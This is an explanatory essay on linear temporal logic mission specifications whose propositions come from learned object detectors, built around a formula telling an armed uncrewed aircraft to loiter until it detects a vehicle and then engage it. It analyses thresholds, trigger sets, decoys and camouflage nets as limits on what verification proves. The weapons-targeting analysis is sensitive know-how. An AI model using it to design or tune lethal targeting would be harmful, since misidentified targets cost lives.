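# Formal mission specifications whose predicates are learned detectors

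## How a mission formula gets its meaning

A formal mission specification uses a logical language with exact rules of meaning to state what a robot or vehicle must do. Engineers prefer it to plain English instructions because software can check a plan against it and can sometimes compute the plan from it. The most common such language is linear temporal logic (LTL). Computer scientists began using it in the late 1970s to reason about programs, and roboticists later adopted it for patrols, deliveries and searches. An LTL formula combines small statements, each true or false at a given moment, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

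Suppose the order to an armed uncrewed aircraft is: loiter until you detect a vehicle, then engage it. One way to write it is

(loiter ∧ ¬engage ∧ ¬vehicle) U (vehicle ∧ engage)

That formula is logically precise, but something has to determine at each moment whether "vehicle" is true. On a real aircraft, a trained image model would do this. To tell whether the formula's precision carries over to the things the aircraft fires at, we need to know where its truth values come from.

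### The formula on a trace of five moments

"Loiter", "engage" and "vehicle" are atomic propositions, the smallest statements in the formula. The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and U means "until". The left side describes an aircraft that is loitering and not engaging while "vehicle" is false, and the right side a moment when "vehicle" and "engage" are both true.

"Until" has a stricter sense here than in everyday speech. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation on robots that follow instructions, gives the standard definition of the strong "until". In symbols, with σ for the sequence of moments and ⊨ for "satisfies":

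σ, t ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is some j ≥ t with σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, i ⊨ φ for every i with t ≤ i < j

The right side must come true at some moment j, and the left side must hold at every moment before it. A trace lists, for each moment, the set of propositions that are true. Here is one with five moments:

| Moment | True propositions | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loiter | true | false |
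| 1 | loiter | true | false |
| 2 | loiter | true | false |
| 3 | vehicle, engage | false | true |
| 4 | loiter | true | false |

The right side holds at moment j = 3 and the left side holds at moments 0, 1 and 2, so the trace satisfies the formula. Moment 4 doesn't affect the result. Logicians call moments 0 to 3 a good prefix because every possible continuation of them also satisfies the formula.

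Read strictly, the formula requires engagement at the first moment at which "vehicle" is true, which is easy to miss in the English order. Suppose that only "loiter" and "vehicle" are true at moment 2, as they would be if the aircraft briefly held its fire so that an operator could look. The left side fails at that moment because "vehicle" is true, and the right side fails because "engage" is false, so the formula is false whatever happens later. An author who wants a pause for human confirmation has to write it in, for instance by dropping ¬vehicle from the left side and adding a proposition "confirmed" to the right.

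If the trace is changed so that only "engage", and not "vehicle", holds at moment 4, it still satisfies the formula, because the formula constrains nothing after the first engagement. Ruling this out requires another clause, G(engage → vehicle), where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then".

For a third change, suppose "loiter" is the only true proposition at all five moments, so no vehicle appears and the aircraft never engages. Whether the formula is false then depends on the version of the logic. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that classical LTL applies to infinite traces, while a variant called LTLf applies to finite ones. Under LTLf the formula is false because no vehicle came. Under classical LTL, five moments are not enough to decide whether it is true, because a vehicle may still appear. Both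 versions constrain only the order of events, so neither limits the wait to a number of minutes. Metric temporal logic, an extension, adds time bounds.

LTL's grammar also has no variables that stand for objects, so "vehicle ∧ engage" is true whenever a vehicle is in view and the aircraft engages any target. An engineer can link the two by defining "engage" as "fire at the object that made 'vehicle' true", but the formula itself doesn't express that link.

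### The labeling function

The second column of the table comes from a labeling function, L, which takes a state and returns the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. A state is the condition of the aircraft and its surroundings at one moment. The usual notation is L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Each label is one of these subsets, so three propositions give eight possible labels.

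The tutorial survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) notes that L groups together all states that share a label. Differences between states in the same group have no effect on whether a formula is satisfied. If the label records both a fuel truck and a school bus as "vehicle", every formula over these three propositions treats the two scenes alike. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) builds this dependence on labels into its definition of satisfaction, under which a robot's trajectory satisfies a formula if its sequence of labels does. Two flights with the same sequence of labels therefore satisfy the same formulas, whatever was on the ground.

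In the method that Tumova and colleagues describe, software first turns the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states that tracks progress using only the labels, which arrive one at a time. The example needs three states, called "waiting", "done" and "failed". From "waiting", the label {loiter} leaves the automaton where it is. The labels {vehicle, engage} and {loiter, vehicle, engage} take it to "done", and the other five of the eight labels take it to "failed".

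The software then combines this automaton with a model of how the vehicle can move. When an action takes the vehicle from state s to state s′, the automaton makes the step that the label L(s) permits. The automaton receives no other information about s. The software then searches the combined graph and finds a path that ends in a cycle, repeated forever, that contains an accepting state. The actions along that path are the plan.

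Model checkers, which test whether a model of a system satisfies a formula, also work with sequences of labels. *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, 2014) uses a model checker to find mission plans. The checker is given the negation of the mission, and the counterexample it returns is a plan, because it is a sequence of labels that fulfils the mission.

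An aircraft cannot make a vehicle appear, so no plan can guarantee the example formula. A common remedy is to prove that the mission succeeds if the environment behaves in a certain way. Here the assumption would be F vehicle ("eventually, vehicle"). Under this assumption, the aircraft can satisfy the formula by loitering without engaging while "vehicle" is missing from the label, and engaging at the first moment it is present. The proof takes two lines and is sound, but it concerns only labels, so it would still hold if L put "vehicle" into the label for every tractor or every shadow. In Quartey's words, a plan of this kind is correct "relative to its specification, grounding, and action model".

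Grounding is the connection between a proposition and the sensor data or computation that determines whether it is true. Some papers use the word more narrowly. In *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021), a grounding function maps nouns and adjectives to objects in the environment, and the labeling function maps in the opposite direction, from states to symbols.

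### Position, fuel and pictures

Some propositions are much harder to ground than others. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sorts them into three groups: state propositions about where the robot is, control propositions that name behaviors the controller can switch on, and observation propositions about the surroundings, which the robot does not control. "Vehicle" is an observation proposition, while "loiter" and "engage" are control propositions, which the controller makes true or false by switching those behaviors on or off.

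Location is the standard case in the literature. Humphrey and colleagues write "drone 1 is at waypoint 3" as an equation between a position and a point on a map, and they treat a restricted zone as a list of such points. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), each basic statement is an inequality over the drone's state. "More than 20 liters of fuel left" and "before 14:00" have the same form. Sensors can be wrong about all of these; a satellite receiver may be off by some meters, and a fuel gauge may stick. But a specification writer can define each proposition without mentioning the sensor, and can state the error in meters or liters. Planners can handle such errors, for instance by using a probability distribution over the robot's possible positions instead of a single position.

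No such definition is available for pictures, because nobody can write down the condition on pixel values under which an image shows a vehicle. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using machine learning in such systems. One is that people cannot program the function themselves, and the other is that a learned model can also perform well on data it has not met before. The paper adds that conventional software can reach very high reliability because it has a specification to meet, which a learned model lacks. A large set of example images, and the numerical weights that training produced from them, take the place of a definition of "vehicle".

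Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car at an intersection in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. Temporal logic can express the right behavior exactly, but the car has to determine whether a pedestrian is crossing and what color the light is from cameras and laser sensors with a partly blocked view. They conclude that labeling functions in practical settings are "by necessity, noisy and uncertain".

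The two kinds are not always clearly separate. Tumova and colleagues give the example "the robot is at a safe distance from a human". The distance is a clearly defined number, but a perception system has to find the human first.

### From detector output to true or false

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each detection has a class label such as "vehicle", a rectangular box marking where the object lies in the image, and a score, usually between 0 and 1, that ranks detections by how strongly the model's computation supports them. The box is approximate, so a box around a book may include part of the table, as in Quartey's example. The score is not necessarily a probability, so detections with a score of 0.8 may not be right 80 percent of the time unless someone has measured their accuracy and adjusted the scores to match.

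LTL has no use for a list with scores. It needs one truth value per proposition per moment, and the usual bridge is a confidence threshold, here θ:

vehicle ∈ L(s) if and only if the detector's list for the image taken in s has an entry with class "vehicle" and score ≥ θ

Suppose the highest "vehicle" scores at the five moments are 0.08, 0.31, 0.46, 0.62 and 0.12 (invented numbers). With θ at 0.5, "vehicle" first becomes true at moment 3 and the aircraft engages, which gives the trace in the table. With θ at 0.4, the aircraft engages at moment 2. With θ at 0.7, "vehicle" stays false and the aircraft is still loitering at the end. The formula does not contain θ and is the same in all three cases, as are the images up to the first engagement.

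Li and colleagues describe a case where a probability cut-off causes an error. A simulated mining robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. It cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite, so it estimates the probability that each grid cell contains gold and counts "gold" as true at 50 percent or more. It gives one pyrite cell a probability of 60 percent. If the robot digs there, its record of the task advances to the delivery stage even though it has dug up pyrite.

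The threshold rule also treats a missing detection as a negative. If the list has no entry for a truck under a camouflage net, then ¬vehicle is true, and the aircraft keeps loitering, as the formula allows. Planners commonly treat any fact missing from their records as false, which simplifies the search. Quartey warns against doing the same in perception, because failure to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book. The formula does not specify whether "vehicle" should mean that a vehicle is there or only that the detector reports one.

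Paden, Liu and Cullen (2018), researchers working on self-driving at Samsung, found in *Accelerated Labeling of Discrete Abstractions for Planning Under LTL Specifications* that the computational bottleneck in this style of planning was converting perceived variables into a labeling function. They moved this step to a graphics processor to keep up with real time.

### Who uses such formulas

Researchers are the main users of formal mission specifications. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) describes linear temporal logic (LTL) as a common language for robot missions, used to produce plans, check whether a mission succeeds, and design the robot's software. The work of Humphrey and colleagues is among the closest to military practice, since Humphrey was at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In their scenario, one operator uses several drones to monitor a road network while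 keeping out of restricted zones. Every proposition concerns location, not what a camera shows. The tests were computations on a desktop computer. For four drones that had to meet at one point of a five-by-five grid without colliding elsewhere, one algorithm took 492 seconds in the hardest case and another took 0.277 seconds. The three researchers judged the use of formal methods for drone missions to be "in its infancy".

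Twelve years later, the applications are more varied. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026) expresses surveillance by drone swarms in LTL, with propositions such as whether the swarm has observed a given point on the map. Language models are now used as translators. In *As You Wish* (2026), which concerns farming, they write both the mission plan and the LTL formulas for checking it. Image recognition appears in this literature too, but it is often simulated. The drones in *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020) fly over a simulated city 150 meters square, and the neural network is replaced by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the recognizer mistakes one class for another. Sun and Shoukry ran their planner on a real robotic vehicle, but Tumova and colleagues, writing in June 2026, describe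 the promising results of many such techniques as obtained "in simulation or under controlled assumptions".

There appears to be no public documentation of a fielded weapon system that takes its missions as temporal-logic formulas. The closest military use on the public record is in AutoGCAS, a system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Verifiable Requirements for Complex Systems*, a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that the laboratory's engineers applied formal requirement patterns to 90 percent of the AutoGCAS requirements. Those formulas describe how flight software must behave and are not used to task missions. Armed forces publish little about their tasking software, so the lack of public documentation is weak evidence that no such weapon system exists.

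The example formula is therefore a model for analysis, not a transcript of a real order. But missions specified without LTL can depend on L in the same way. A behavior tree, another common way to program robots, or a plain "if" statement that waits for "vehicle" before it releases a weapon gets its truth value from the same detector and threshold.

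## Is the proposition about the world or about the detector?

Under the threshold rule, "vehicle" is true when the detector reports a vehicle. A commander who signs the mission order will normally take the word to mean that a vehicle is there. The formula therefore has two possible labeling functions, and a flight can satisfy it under one and violate it under the other.

### Two labeling functions for one formula

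On the world reading, the labeling function is

vehicle ∈ L_W(s) if and only if a vehicle is in the camera's field of view in state s

On the detector reading, the labeling function L_D is the threshold rule with cut-off θ. It needs more detailed states than L_W. The same truck on the same road produces different images depending on dust, light and camera noise, so the state s has to include the image for L_D(s) to have a single value.

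On the detector reading, "vehicle" means only that the detector reported a vehicle, so the label is correct by definition, barring a software fault between the detector and the planner. But then the formula is no longer about vehicles. An engineer could rename the proposition "output 17" without changing any plan or proof. On the world reading, the formula expresses what the commander meant, but the aircraft has no access to L_W. It acts on L_D, so its label is wrong whenever L_D differs from L_W.

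"More than 20 liters of fuel left" can also describe either the tank or the gauge, but a mechanic can drain the tank to measure the gauge's error.

The English order was to loiter until you *detect* a vehicle, and that verb combines both readings, since nobody can detect a vehicle that isn't there. A formula that respects this needs two propositions. Let "reported" have the detector reading and "vehicle" the world reading. The order then becomes

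(loiter ∧ ¬engage ∧ ¬reported) U (reported ∧ engage), together with G(engage → vehicle)

The aircraft can follow the first part, which concerns only its own behavior and detector. The second part is the condition that matters to the commander, but the aircraft cannot check it directly.

### How a proof changes its subject

Suppose engineers program the aircraft to fire only when "reported" is in the label, and only at the object that the detector reported. They want to show that it engages nothing but vehicles. The argument has three lines:

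1. G(engage → reported), which is true because of how they programmed the controller.
2. G(reported → vehicle), which is a claim about the detector.
3. G(engage → vehicle), which follows from lines 1 and 2.

Software can prove line 1 for every possible flight without processing any images. Line 2 is false as soon as the detector reports a decoy as a vehicle. The usual notation uses the name "vehicle" for both propositions. Line 2 then becomes G(vehicle → vehicle), which is trivially true, so nobody would write it down, and line 1 becomes G(engage → vehicle), which looks exactly like line 3. The engineers have made no logical error, but anyone who reads "verified: the aircraft engages only vehicles" in their summary will take it as a statement about the world.

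The opposite mistake is also possible. An investigator who finds that the aircraft destroyed a decoy may conclude that the software violated its specification, but it didn't if the specification was about what the detector reported.

### A decoy, a hulk, a tractor and a net

Both readings give an answer for an ordinary truck in the open, and it is usually the same answer. They differ on harder objects. The results in the right-hand column below are only likely, since a particular detector might respond differently.

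| Object in view | "Vehicle" on the world reading | "Vehicle" on the detector reading |
|---|---|---|
| Inflatable decoy of a tank | False | True, if the decoy is a good one |
| Burnt-out hulk | Depends on whether a wreck still counts as a vehicle | Depends on how annotators labeled wrecks |
| Tractor | True in the ordinary sense, false if the commander meant military vehicles | Depends on how annotators labeled farm machinery |
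| Truck under a camouflage net | True | False, if the net works |

Suppose the mission uses the original one-proposition formula, (loiter ∧ ¬engage ∧ ¬vehicle) U (vehicle ∧ engage), and the aircraft engages the decoy at moment 3. Under the detector reading, the label at that moment is {vehicle, engage}, which completes the mission. Under the world reading, the label is {engage}. The left side fails because the aircraft is engaging, and the right side fails because there is no vehicle, so nothing that happens afterwards can make the formula true.

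When the truck is under the net, the detector's label is {loiter} but the world label is {loiter, vehicle}, so the formula is already false at moment 0 on the world reading. On that reading, it requires the aircraft to engage a truck it cannot see, which is impossible and presumably not what the commander asked for. This is a second reason to use two propositions, with "reported" in the waiting condition and "vehicle" in the condition on firing.

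The hulk and the tractor pose a different problem, which a better sensor would not solve. Someone who stood beside the hulk and knew everything about it would still have to decide whether the word "vehicle" covers it. The world reading is exact only once somebody has decided which things count as vehicles. The detector reading always gives a definite answer, but that answer comes from annotators who labeled the training images and may never have considered this mission.

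### Why pixels cannot define a vehicle

To close the gap, engineers would have to prove line 2, which requires a definition of "vehicle" that a proof can use. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) conclude that when a network's task mimics human perception, a formal specification of the task is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. In a later talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asks how to specify "a car".

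Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020) explain in *CAMUS* why the attempt fails. A theorem about a perception network f would have the form "for every image x in a certain set, f(x) has a certain property". The set of all images is easy to define as every grid of pixels with values from 0 to 255. But most of these grids are noise, and nobody can write down which ones make sense, let alone which ones contain a pedestrian in any weather and from any camera angle. A formula that picked out the pedestrian images without error would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

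Decoys impose a stricter limit. If a decoy and a real tank produce identical images, any function of the pixels gives them the same label, but L_W gives them different labels. L_W is therefore not a function of the image, and a definition in pixels could capture at most "looks like a vehicle from here".

Machine learning researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming the definition. Bensalem and colleagues assume a "ground truth function" that assigns every input its correct label, and they measure a network's error as the total probability of the inputs on which it disagrees with this function. In practice, human annotators supply the function's values for a sample of images. If two annotators label an image differently, as might well happen with a hulk, some error remains however good the training is.

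Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system first and leaving the network's task undefined. Their example is an automatic emergency brake:

G[AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

Whenever the automated vehicle (AV) is moving, its distance from any obstacle must exceed Δ. This requirement does not mention the network's inputs or outputs, and a simulator can compute the distance. It also separates harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. In his talk, Seshia shows one misclassified image that does not matter for braking and another that is a hazard.

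This helps less for the armed aircraft, because its system-level requirement, G(engage → vehicle), still contains the class name. A braking system has to avoid hitting objects of almost every class, so an obstacle's class makes little difference to whether a collision is bad, whereas the aircraft has to hit one class and spare the others.

### Human perception as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, accept that a full specification may be out of reach. They require instead that a change to an image that doesn't affect what people perceive should not improperly affect the detector's output. Each requirement names a mathematical transformation of the image, a range for its strength, and the outputs that must stay the same or change to match. For example, if an object moves across the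 picture, its box should move with it while its class stays the same. To find the range, software increases the strength of the transformation until a person would notice, according to a measure of image quality based on research into human vision.

One demonstration added random noise to a street photograph. By the measure used, the noise stayed invisible up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and reported a car that it had missed in the original photograph. On an aircraft's mission, such noise could switch "vehicle" from false to true while nothing in the scene changed. The demonstration used one photograph and a detector from 2020, so it shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

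Requirements of this form only compare the detector with itself. A detector that never reports anything would meet all of them, and so would one that consistently labels tractors as tanks. The method also covers only changes that someone can write as a transformation. Hu and colleagues leave out a pedestrian's change of clothes for this reason, and a net thrown over a truck would be just as hard to write. The method assumes that human perception is the right standard, which is reasonable for street signs. But decoys and camouflage nets are made to deceive people, so a detector that matched human perception perfectly could still be wrong about both.

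### Labels from a simulator

In a simulator the truth of "vehicle" is known, because somebody put the vehicle into the scene. Girard-Satabin and colleagues build their method on this. Let s be a list of scene settings, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, and let g be the simulator, which turns s into an image. If p is the perception network, the property to prove is

∀s ∈ S, Φ(s, p∘g(s))

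For every possible setting s (∀s ∈ S), the required relation Φ holds between s and what the network computes from the image of s. The small circle means that g is applied first, then p. In the strictest version, the network has to recover the settings exactly, so that p∘g(s) = s. A looser version allows a small error. A proof of this property covers every scene that the simulator can generate, not only the scenes that somebody tested. The proof would establish line 2 within the simulated world.

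Their experiment was much smaller than this ambition. The images were black-and-white grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels, with white pixels representing obstacles. The network had to raise an alert if any white pixel lay in the lower half. The researchers used four general-purpose solvers to try to prove that it never missed one. A solver called z3 succeeded in 0.04 seconds, 30.2 seconds and 434 seconds for the three sizes, and at 7 × 7 it was the only one to finish within an hour. The two larger networks were trained on 500 images each, out of 2,672 and 19,650 possible ones, so the proof covered many images outside their training data. But "a white pixel in the lower half" is already an exact definition in terms of pixels, so the toy problem lacks the difficulty that the method is meant to overcome. The researchers left encoding a realistic simulator in logic for later work.

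Even a full-sized proof would carry over to real flights only if the simulated images were realistic and the scenes varied enough, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge. The approach does help with the four test objects, because whoever builds the scenes must include hulks and tractors and explicitly record whether each counts as a vehicle. Decoys remain a problem. If the simulator renders a decoy and a tank identically, no network can tell which of them was in the scene, so the property is false and cannot be proved. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that the looser version does not need a different image for every setting because it tolerates small errors, but an error in a true-or-false setting cannot be small.

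### A second network that recognizes the property

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network from Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point to steer toward. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left". The steering condition is a simple inequality on the network's outputs, but they could not write the road condition as a constraint on the input pixels.

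The team therefore trained a second, smaller network to stand in for the missing definition. People labeled images by whether the road bent to the right, and the small network learned to reproduce those labels from the values in one of the steering network's last layers. A solver could then search for a combination of values in that layer that made the small network output "bends right" and the steering network output "far left". If no such combination exists, the statement is proved. To keep the search manageable, the team considered only values within the range that the training images had produced, and required a monitor on the car to raise a warning if a value fell outside it.

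With this setup they proved that the network never outputs a far-left direction on a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it never outputs straight ahead. For some other properties, such as traffic in the adjacent lane, the second network did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the steering network discards information it doesn't need for steering, so its last layers contain little for the second network to learn from.

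The proof assumes that a second network with a perfect score on its training images is also right about every other image. Cheng and colleagues call this "perfect generalization." Without it, their guarantee weakens from certainty to a probability of 1 − γ, provided that the training images themselves are safe. Here γ is the probability that an image has the property and the second network misses it.

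For "vehicle", the method would replace the missing definition with a second detector. The theorem would then relate one network's output to another's, so the proposition would still be about the detector rather than the world. The two networks would also tend to fail together, because the second takes its input from inside the first. If a decoy produces the same internal values in the first network as a tank does, both networks will give the same answers for the decoy as for the tank.

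### Naming the detector's output in the formula

The fourth response is to treat the proposition explicitly as a statement about the detector's output, not about the world. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for this purpose. Its formulas are about a stream of video frames, each with a list of objects the detector reported. Each object has an identity number, a class, a confidence score and a bounding box.

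One requirement for self-driving cars concerns cyclists. In TQTL it is

□ ∀id@x, ((C(x, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □ y.((x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6)))

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every frame from here on (another sign for G) |
| ∀id@x | For every object reported in this frame, with its number stored as id and the frame's number as x |
| C(x, id) = Cyclist | The detector gave this object the class "cyclist" in frame x |
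| P(x, id) > 0.7 | Its confidence was above 0.7 |
| → | If … then |
| y. | Store the number of the current frame as y |
| x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5 | Frame y is frame x or one of the next five |
| C(y, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6 | The detector still gives the object this class, with confidence above 0.6 |

The formula requires that once the detector has labeled an object a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it keeps that label with confidence above 0.6 for five more frames. Skysong Innovations, which markets Arizona State University's inventions, points out that software can check this without knowing what was really on the road. The university's patent document *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* also contains a weaker version, which allows the cyclist label to disappear if the detector reports a pedestrian less than 40 pixels away with confidence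 above 0.6. The example data satisfy that version whether the rider got off the bicycle or the detector changed its output for no good reason.

Such inconsistency can be dangerous. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the fatal 2018 collision of an Uber test car with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not classify her consistently, so it could not predict her path. Such checks are also fast enough to run while a vehicle is moving. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) monitored a detector in a driving simulator for objects that appeared with high confidence but had been missing or doubtful one frame earlier. With ten objects in view, each check took about half a millisecond.

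The same notation would improve the mission formula. In place of "vehicle", an engineer could write

∃id@x, (C(x, id) = Vehicle ∧ P(x, id) ≥ θ)

where ∃ means "there is at least one". The confidence threshold is now part of the formula, so anyone who reviews the order can see it. The object also has a name, id, which a rule for firing could use to link the shot to the object that was reported. Balakrishnan and colleagues listed control inputs as future work, so that link would go beyond what their tool could handle in 2021.

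The notation cannot catch an error that the detector makes consistently. A decoy that scores 0.95 as a vehicle in every frame passes the consistency checks. A truck under a net never enters the stream, so "for every object" does not include it. The checks also assume that tracking software gives the same object the same number from frame to frame.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues, whose Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic extends TQTL with statements about areas and overlaps, mention a way to restore the world reading. The stream can contain human annotations as well as detector outputs, and a formula can then limit how often and under what conditions the two may differ. On such a recording, software can check line 2 of the proof, G(reported → vehicle), frame by frame. "Vehicle" then means that an annotator marked a vehicle, and annotators make mistakes too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistencies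 when they checked the human labels in public driving datasets. During a mission there are no annotations, so the aircraft can check line 1 in flight but not line 2.

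## What it means for a target class to be fixed

The target class is the kind of object that the people who authorize a mission intend it to engage. Someone who claims that a formula keeps the target class fixed may have any of four things in mind:

- the name: the formula contains the word "vehicle" from start to finish
- the function: the same computation decides when "vehicle" is true, with the same weights, confidence threshold and image processing
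- the trigger set: the same objects make "vehicle" true
- the match: the objects that make "vehicle" true are the ones in the target class

None of the first three guarantees the one below it.

### A new function under the same name

Suppose a ground crew installs an improved detector overnight, or lowers the threshold θ from 0.5 to 0.4 because the aircraft missed a truck the day before. A lower threshold alone can make the engagement happen earlier, as in the five-moment flight with invented scores. The text of the formula stays the same, so an officer who compares today's order with yesterday's will see no difference.

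Engineers can keep the function a detector computes fixed nearly as easily as its name. When reviewers approve a detector, the engineers compute a checksum from its weights and settings, a short number that almost certainly changes if anything in the files changes. Before takeoff, they compute it again and check that the two numbers match.

### Frozen weights and a moving camera

The trigger set is harder to fix. Let f(x) be the highest "vehicle" score that the detector gives to image x. Freezing f and θ fixes the set of images that count as a detection:

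I = {x : f(x) ≥ θ}

But the aircraft fires at trucks, and one truck produces a different image at every range and angle. Write img(o, c) for the image that an object o produces under conditions c, which include range, angle, light and background. The trigger set is then

T(c) = {o : img(o, c) ∈ I}

Even if engineers protect the weights, T still depends on c, which changes throughout the flight. Suppose a truck scores 0.83 from the side at 500 meters, 0.44 from behind at the same range, and 0.21 at 3 kilometers (these numbers are also invented). With θ at 0.5, the truck belongs to the trigger set only when viewed from the side at 500 meters.

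One could remove c by counting every object that triggers the detector under at least one permitted condition, or only those that trigger it under all of them. Both sets are fixed once the weights and permitted conditions are fixed, but neither is much use if the conditions vary widely. The "at least one" set probably includes sheds and boulders that look like a truck from one angle, and the "all" set may be empty, since any truck is too small to detect from far enough away. Narrower conditions bring the two sets closer together. A claim that the trigger set is fixed therefore has to state the ranges, angles and light for which it holds.

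A US Army dataset contains more than half a million images of only ten targets. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists them as seven military vehicles, an artillery piece, a pickup and a sport vehicle. An Army laboratory filmed them at 500-meter intervals from 1 to 5 kilometers away, producing 286 videos of 1,800 frames each. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes how the vehicles drove in rough circles, by day and by night, so that the cameras recorded them from the front, back and sides. That paper used only the ranges up to 2 kilometers, partly because the cameras, which date from 2006, showed the more distant vehicles at low resolution. Researchers commonly train on this dataset at short range and test at long range, according to *YOLOatr* (2025), which calls such test data "decorrelated"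 from the training data.

Even turning the camera can change a model's answer. *TDBench* (2025) tested general-purpose vision-language models on overhead images, each shown in four orientations, as a drone would see the same scene on four headings. When asked whether an object was present, GPT-4o was right 80.5 percent of the time in a single orientation but only 64.5 percent in all four. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 89.5 and 81 percent. The questions were multiple-choice, and the paper attributes the drop to fewer lucky guesses. In a mission formula, however, a guess that changes with the aircraft's heading still changes the label. In a simulator, with cameras 5 to 150 meters above the same scenes, accuracy generally fell with altitude. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025 and were not military detectors, and newer models may do better.

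Unusual poses have a similar effect. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), four of five image networks recognized all 51 objects when they were upright, and the fifth missed one. The networks did worse when the objects were in unusual poses, and people with unlimited viewing time clearly beat them. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested more networks and measured accuracy drops of 14.5 to 45.5 percent. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) still lists altitude and vehicle orientation among the main challenges for drones.

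Mission planners can take some of this into account. The search drone in *HEROIC* (2026) needs its target to cover at least 30 pixels, which gives a maximum detection range R for each kind of target. From altitude a, the drone can then detect the target only within a circle on the ground of radius

d(a) = √(R² − a²)

If R is 20 meters, the radius is 16 meters at an altitude of 12 meters and 12 meters at an altitude of 16 meters. An object 14 meters to the side drops out of the trigger set when the drone climbs from 12 to 16 meters, although neither the object nor the detector has changed. The planner chooses the altitude by balancing the size of this circle against the area of ground that the camera covers, and it sets the spacing between sweeps from R. These calculations account only for size and range, but a target with enough pixels can still be at an angle that the detector handles badly.

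### A stable set of the wrong objects

Suppose that in tests, every truck and every tractor triggers the detector from every permitted range and angle, and nothing else does. The trigger set is completely stable, but it doesn't match the target class if the commander meant military vehicles. A detector trained on the Army dataset with all ten targets labeled "vehicle" could produce the same mismatch with the pickup.

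The match can also hold at first and fail later, because membership of the target class may depend on something other than an object's appearance. Suppose the commander wants to engage enemy tanks whose crews are still fighting. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that target recognition software could not tell whether a target had surrendered. The one known exception was a sentry gun, since retired, that could detect raised arms. A tank whose crew has surrendered leaves the target class but may look the same as before. If it does, the aircraft will engage it by mistake because the trigger set has not changed.

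### The argument that symbols preserve the class

Engineers sometimes call the formula and its propositions the symbolic layer, to distinguish them from the network underneath. The argument that this layer preserves the target class has three premises:

1. The formula uses a finite vocabulary, and the responsible people have approved every symbol in it.
2. Each symbol has a fixed function that decides when it is true.
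3. The function for "vehicle" picks out the target class.

The conclusion is that the mission can engage only members of the target class. This follows from the premises, given a clause such as G(engage → vehicle) and a rule that the aircraft fires at the object it reported. But the premises require different senses of "fixed".

Premise 1 needs only a fixed name, which anyone can check by reading the formula. Premise 2 needs a fixed function, which a checksum can confirm. Premise 3 concerns the trigger set and the match, under all the conditions that the aircraft may meet. It restates the earlier claim G(reported → vehicle), and neither an approved word nor a frozen file is evidence for it. The word "fixed" doesn't occur in premise 3, so a reader who has just accepted premises about approval and fixed functions can easily assume they cover it. Without premise 3, the other two show only that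 the aircraft engages nothing except what an approved detector reports as a vehicle.

For the conclusion, though, premise 3 claims more than it needs to. If K is the target class and C the set of permitted conditions, it is enough that

T(c) ⊆ K for every c in C

Everything that triggers the detector must belong to the class, but the detector may miss some members of the class. The conclusion still holds if the aircraft overlooks a truck. Engineers can therefore raise the threshold θ to exclude other objects, accepting that the detector will miss some real targets. This usually helps, but it does not exclude a decoy that scores as high as a tank.

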